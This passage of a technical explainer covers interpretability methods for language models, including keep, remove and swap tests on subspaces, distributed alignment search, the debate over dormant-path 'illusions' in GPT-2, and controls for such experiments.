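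Internal evidence can nevertheless help to predict behaviour on new inputs. Li and colleagues found that models were more likely to apply the nesting rule to new strings if they had a head whose attention followed the nesting of the brackets on familiar strings. Yet some of these heads worked against the rule, and switching off attention in models that had them improved accuracy. On the new strings, a quarter of the heads of one type also switched from attending to brackets that obeyed the nesting rule to attending to brackets that broke it. The attention patterns therefore predicted which rule a model would follow but did not show how it followed the rule.

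In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used causal subspaces to predict whether a language model's answer would be right. They found a subspace that carries an intermediate result on familiar inputs, such as whether a price lies above a lower limit. For each new input, they copied only the part of the activation in that subspace into the model's runs on several familiar prompts. If the model then gave the same answer as on the new input, they took this as a sign that it was still using the known mechanism on that input and was probably right.

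This method and a related one were tested on five tasks, with changes such as replacing dollars with lira. Copying the subspace ranked right answers above wrong ones better than earlier methods did, improving the average score by 13.84 per cent. The approach checks each new input separately, so it does not assume that the subspace works on all of them. But it could give false alarms where a model succeeds in a way that the known subspace does not capture, as the bracket model did on unseen structures.

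## Can a subspace intervention succeed for the wrong reason?

Copying a subspace from one run into another, as Huang and colleagues did, can change a model's answer even if the model doesn't normally use that subspace. Removing a subspace that the model does use may leave the answer unchanged. The conclusion a researcher can draw therefore depends on the kind of intervention and on what else in the model could have produced the result.

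### Keeping, removing and swapping

A keep test replaces a vector with its projection onto the subspace. If the model still does the task, the subspace is sufficient on those inputs. The Chinchilla compression was a keep test with the means added back.

A remove test replaces the projection onto the subspace, usually with its dataset average, and leaves the rest unchanged. If performance falls, the subspace is necessary, given everything that remains. The choice of replacement matters because if a head needs a fixed value to distinguish labels from other tokens, substituting zero does damage but substituting the average does not.

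A swap test takes two inputs and exchanges only their projections onto the subspace. Lee and colleagues' experiments on keys also exchanged only the projection, but not between two inputs. If the output changes as it would if one variable had taken its value from the other input, that is evidence that the subspace carries that variable. Neither of the other tests provides this evidence, because a head can need a subspace even when the projection onto it is the same on every prompt.

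The tests can disagree when a head has two ways of doing the same thing. Suppose the query is (5, 5), the key at the right label is (1, 1) and the key at a wrong label is (−1, −1).

| Change to the keys | Scores, right and wrong label | Attention on right label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 and −10 | over 0.999 |
| Keep the first dimension, remove the second | 5 and −5 | over 0.999 |
| Keep the second dimension, remove the first | 5 and −5 | over 0.999 |
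| Remove both | 0 and 0 | 0.5 |
| Swap the first dimension only | 0 and 0 | 0.5 |
| Swap both | −10 and 10 | under 0.001 |

Either dimension is sufficient on its own, so neither is necessary. Removing one dimension at a time would suggest that the head needs neither, and keeping only the first might suggest that the head uses nothing else. Swapping one dimension reveals the second, because the attention shifts only halfway.

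### Training a subspace to match a hypothesis

Lieberum and colleagues found their subspace before interpreting it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which reverses the order. The researcher first writes a small causal model of the task, such as "work out which name came first, then choose the other", and then trains a subspace to act as one of its variables.

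1. Rotate the activation into new coordinates with a learnable rotation. Assign some coordinates to each variable and treat the rest as irrelevant. (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives a more general version with any invertible map.)
2. Run two prompts, replace one variable's coordinates in the first with those from the second, rotate back and let the model finish.
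3. Work out what the causal model would output after the same replacement.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent until the two outputs agree as often as possible. The language model's own weights stay fixed.
5. On new pairs of prompts, count how often they agree. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for every variable means all possible interventions have the same effect in the causal model and the network. In the original method, the researcher must set the size of the subspace. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that also learns the size, using mask values between 0 and 1.

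A perfect score doesn't establish what a subspace encodes. The study that introduced DAS found perfect matches for two relations, equality between two things and entailment between two words. However, the entailment subspace split into parts that encoded the identities of the words. Swapping it changed the relation because the words determine whether one entails the other. The equality subspace did not split in this way.

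Lieberum and colleagues say that their SVD-based method is less likely than DAS to produce a pathological subspace that overfits the proposed feature, but more likely to miss a subspace that matters. An SVD probably missed the weak depth code in the bracket model in this way. DAS can find a weak direction, but it can also build one that the model never uses.

### Swaps that use a dormant path

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how this can happen. Let d and e be perpendicular unit vectors. The activations vary along d, but nothing later in the model responds to d, so it is causally disconnected. Later components would respond to e, but e is dormant because the activations have the same value along it on every input.

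Now swap along the direction between them, v = (d + e)/√2, from an activation h_B into an activation h_A. Since the two do not differ along e, the result is

h_A + (v · (h_B − h_A)) v = h_A + ½ (d · (h_B − h_A)) (d + e).

The change along d has no effect, but the swap also moves the activation along e, by half the difference between the inputs along d, and this affects later components. Swapping along d alone or e alone would have no effect. Makelov and colleagues prove that an equal mixture of d and e has the largest effect, because the effect of a direction at an angle α to d is proportional to cos α sin α. A method that searches for directions with large effects may therefore find such mixtures.

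Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. The first hidden number is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant, meaning it is 0 for every input. Suppose we run the network on an input of 1 and replace the hidden numbers' component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the component from an input of 5. This changes (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5, as it would if the swap had copied the third number instead.

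Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the inhibition heads and the name movers that read their position signal, and earlier work had found no significant contribution from it. This MLP has 3,072 hidden numbers but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden space have no effect on its output. They trained one direction in the MLP's hidden layer and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how much each swap reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A reduction of 100 per cent means that the model has no preference on average.

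| Part swapped | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Its disconnected part only | 0% | 13.9% |

Swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the original answer, but swapping one direction within it removed almost half of the model's preference. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the effect. The direction's two parts had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture the algebra predicts.

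The direction in the residual stream passed the same test. Every direction there can affect at least one later head, so the researchers counted a direction as connected if it changes the output of the name movers' query matrices. Removing the disconnected part made little difference.

The researchers tested the directions on new names, places, objects and sentence templates, so ordinary overfitting does not explain the MLP result. A direction they trained on an MLP with random weights had an even larger effect. The layer's location between the heads that send the signal and those that receive it seems to matter more than what the layer has learned. The researchers expect to find such directions in many MLPs between communicating components, and recommend using DAS at bottlenecks such as the residual stream.

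### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations vary in whatever directions the inputs produce, and that there is no reason for those directions to be perpendicular to the ones that later weights ignore. They see what Makelov and colleagues found as a fact about how the network represents information.

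They argue that the proposed test would reject even the third hidden number, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine in the toy network. That direction, (0, 0, 1), has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping with this remaining vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

This calculation depends on leaving the remaining vector shorter than one. The formula for a swap assumes a direction of length one, and rescaling the vector to that length gives exactly 5. This removes the discrepancy, although Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make it larger. The disputed direction also gives 5 after rescaling, and 2.6 without it, so in this network both directions pass the test or both fail it. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in the toy network, since rotating the hidden layer makes the two directions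 exchange roles. Their argument about GPT-2 depends on treating the MLP and the residual stream as separate components.

In their reply, Wu and colleagues also question the evidence. The MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that the logit difference can halve while a prediction hardly changes, for instance when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025.

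That example is not typical of this experiment. The average logit difference was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 in favour of the right name. Removing 46.7 per cent of that difference leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1, which is a substantial change but not enough to alter the answer. So Wu and colleagues are right that nobody has found the name-position variable in this MLP, but the trained direction has an effect that the whole layer lacks, and this is enough to support the objection.

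Makelov and colleagues considered another explanation for that effect. The MLP might contain two subspaces that both carry the signal and normally cancel, so that when one is swapped, they no longer cancel. They think this is unlikely, partly because the effect also appears with random weights.

A second experiment, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, seems weaker. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to change the model's answer from "Paris" to "Rome". Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only encode "give the other prompt's answer". They argue that a fair test needs to train on many pairs and test on different ones.

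The two groups largely agree on where the name-position signal is located. Wu and colleagues reached an interchange accuracy of about 70 per cent in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4 per cent in the MLP. Single heads in layer 8 scored zero, but leaving out head 8.6 or 8.10 lowered the joint score most. A failed swap in one head may therefore mean that several heads share the variable.

### What the objection means for queries and keys

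The toy network can also serve as an attention head if we treat the hidden numbers (x, 0, x) as a key and the output weights (0, 2, 1) as a query. The score is then x. The table shows the scores for two keys, with x = 5 and x = 1, in that order.

| Direction in the keys | Keep only it | Remove it | Swap it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third axis, (0, 0, 1) | 5 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 5 |
| Diagonal, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 5 |

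All three tests give the same results for the third axis and the diagonal, so passing them does not single out one direction. The head's geometry does not distinguish them either, because rotating queries and keys together changes no score, and a suitable rotation turns the diagonal into an axis. More varied inputs can distinguish them. For example, a key of (1, 0, 5) has a score of 5. Keeping only the third axis reproduces that score, but keeping only the diagonal gives 1.

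A case with no genuine path is easier to detect. If the query is (0, 2) and the keys are (5, 0) and (1, 0), both scores are zero, so exchanging the whole keys changes nothing. Swapping only their components along (1, 1)/√2 changes the scores to −4 and 4, and almost all the attention goes to the second key. The full-rank control reveals the problem, because the compressed swap has an effect and the full swap has none.

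In general, replacing part of key k_a with the corresponding part of k_b along a direction v changes the score by

(v · q)(v · (k_b − k_a)).

A direction affects where a head attends only if the keys differ along it and the query has a component along it. In an MLP, the output weights determine which directions have no effect, whereas in a head this depends on which queries occur. If W_Q has full rank, every direction in the keys could affect the score for some query, but the queries in one task may have components along only a few of them.

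In Chinchilla's correct-letter heads, for example, the queries consist of a fixed mean plus deltas that vary mostly in three dimensions. If they varied only in those three, at least 124 of the 128 directions in the keys would have no effect on the scores, though the label keys might still vary along some of them. The direction in which the mean query matches all labels equally is plausibly dormant. A direction that combined this dormant direction with an ineffective one along which the label keys vary could move attention from one label to another without using list position.

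The SVD that Lieberum and colleagues used would probably not find this combination. They subtracted the means first, so a direction along which neither queries nor keys vary contributes nothing to the SVD. If the queries do vary along the dormant direction, the SVD may keep both directions, but a swap then copies each coordinate separately. The scores stay the same because the keys do not differ along the dormant direction and the query has no component along the other. The problem arises only when the subspace contains the diagonal between the two directions but not the whole plane.

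### Compensation by later components

A patch can also seem weaker or stronger than it is because later components react to it. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference, compression destroys 1 of that, and later components compensate for 70 per cent of any loss. The final logit difference falls by only 0.3, so the compression seems to do almost no damage. Removing the whole head lowers it by 0.9. Dividing 0.3 by 0.9 gives the true share of the head's contribution that compression destroys, one third, but only if the compensation is proportional to the damage. A backup head that reacts only to large losses would produce a different ratio.

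Lieberum and colleagues warn that such a reaction could completely hide a component's effect, and that it might be an artefact of patching rather than part of how the untouched model works. They suggest that total and direct effects in Chinchilla may also differ because later layers tone down logits that are too strong, or because mixing activations from two prompts has unintended consequences.

A swap in the residual stream can overstate how much a particular head uses a subspace, because the swap may also affect other heads. In GPT-2, swapping along the trained direction in the residual stream reduced the logit difference by 140.7 per cent, compared with 111.5 per cent for a direction calculated from the name movers' attention alone. Makelov and colleagues suggest that the trained direction also affects other heads, such as backup name movers.

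The Chinchilla compression matched its full-rank control on both direct and total effects for queries and keys, so compensation probably doesn't explain that result.

### Subspaces for tracking beliefs

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) combined features of SVD and DAS. They took the singular vectors of a set of activations and trained a sparse mask to select those that make the model produce a predicted answer. The candidate directions come from the data, and the hypothesis affects only which ones the mask keeps. This leaves less freedom to construct a dormant path than training an arbitrary rotation does.

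Their main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct and short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. The model has to say what one character believes a container holds. The researchers proposed that the last token initially holds a pointer to the first or second drink in the story, and later holds the drink itself.

To test this, they swapped activations between a story with the answer "coffee" and another with the answer "tea". The second story had different drinks and introduced the characters and containers in the reverse order. If the swap moved the drink, the first story's answer should become "tea". If it moved only the pointer, the answer should become "beer", the other drink in the first story. Swaps at layers 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", and swaps after layer 56 produced "tea".

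Wu and colleagues' objection about factual recall does not apply to the "beer" result, because a subspace that only carried the other prompt's answer would have produced "tea". Swapping the selected subspace also had the same effect as swapping the whole vector, whereas the two effects differed in GPT-2's MLP. The evidence comes from 80 stories that the model already answered correctly, and the swaps were made in the residual stream rather than in the queries and keys of individual heads.

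### Testing labelled features in the indirect-object heads

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, applied all three kinds of test to the indirect-object heads. They approximated each activation as

â = average + indirect-object vector + subject vector + position vector.

Each vector is the average activation for a particular name or word order, minus the overall average. The researchers already knew the names and their order, so they could calculate these vectors without searching for them.

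The keep test replaced the activation a with â. The remove test replaced a with the remainder, a − â, plus the average of â, and compared the damage with that from replacing a with its average. If the remainder contains nothing useful, these two replacements do equal damage. The labelled vectors did well on both tests.

Each edit changed a feature by subtracting the vector for its old value and adding the vector for its new one. More than 80 per cent of the time, the model made the same prediction after the edit as it did after a real activation with the new value was swapped in. This match is weaker evidence that the edit worked for the subject's name, because leaving the activation unchanged often gave the same prediction as the real swap.

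This is good evidence that the three labels describe the information these heads need, but it is not a low-rank result. Each activation uses only three vectors, but different names have different vectors, so together the vectors could span most or all of a head's 64 dimensions.

### Controls

A random subspace of the same dimension shows whether intervening on any subspace of that dimension would work. It can be a weak control, because three random directions in a 128-dimensional head contain on average only 2.3 per cent of a vector's squared length, so intervening on a subspace chosen for high variance makes a larger change. A stricter control would draw its directions from those with the most variance.

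The control for a trained subspace should have the same opportunity to learn. The MLP with random weights met this standard, and the trained direction failed the comparison. In the 2024 study, Makelov and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each activation from a few features learned without labels. As a control, they froze the features at random directions and trained the rest of the autoencoder. Edits with these random features worked much worse than edits with features learned from indirect-object sentences, but about as well as edits with features learned from general web text. Without this control, the web-text edits might have looked more meaningful than they were.

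Testing the complement (everything outside the subspace) can reveal duplicate and cancelling paths. In the head where either dimension was enough, keeping only the complement also preserves the attention. In the head with no genuine path, swapping along the complement, (1, −1)/√2, changes the two scores to 4 and −4, the opposite of what the first swap produced. Sun and colleagues tested the remainder of their decision heads' outputs, but neither of the two checks on Chinchilla's compressed heads patched only the other 125 dimensions.

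Testing on held-out inputs guards against a subspace that fits only its training examples. Makelov and colleagues found that DAS overfit when they trained it on only a few names. But a subspace that works on new names and sentences may still use a dormant path, as the MLP direction did. To rule one out, the researcher needs to compare the subspace with the whole vector and include inputs on which competing explanations predict different answers, as in the belief-tracking stories with "beer" and "tea".
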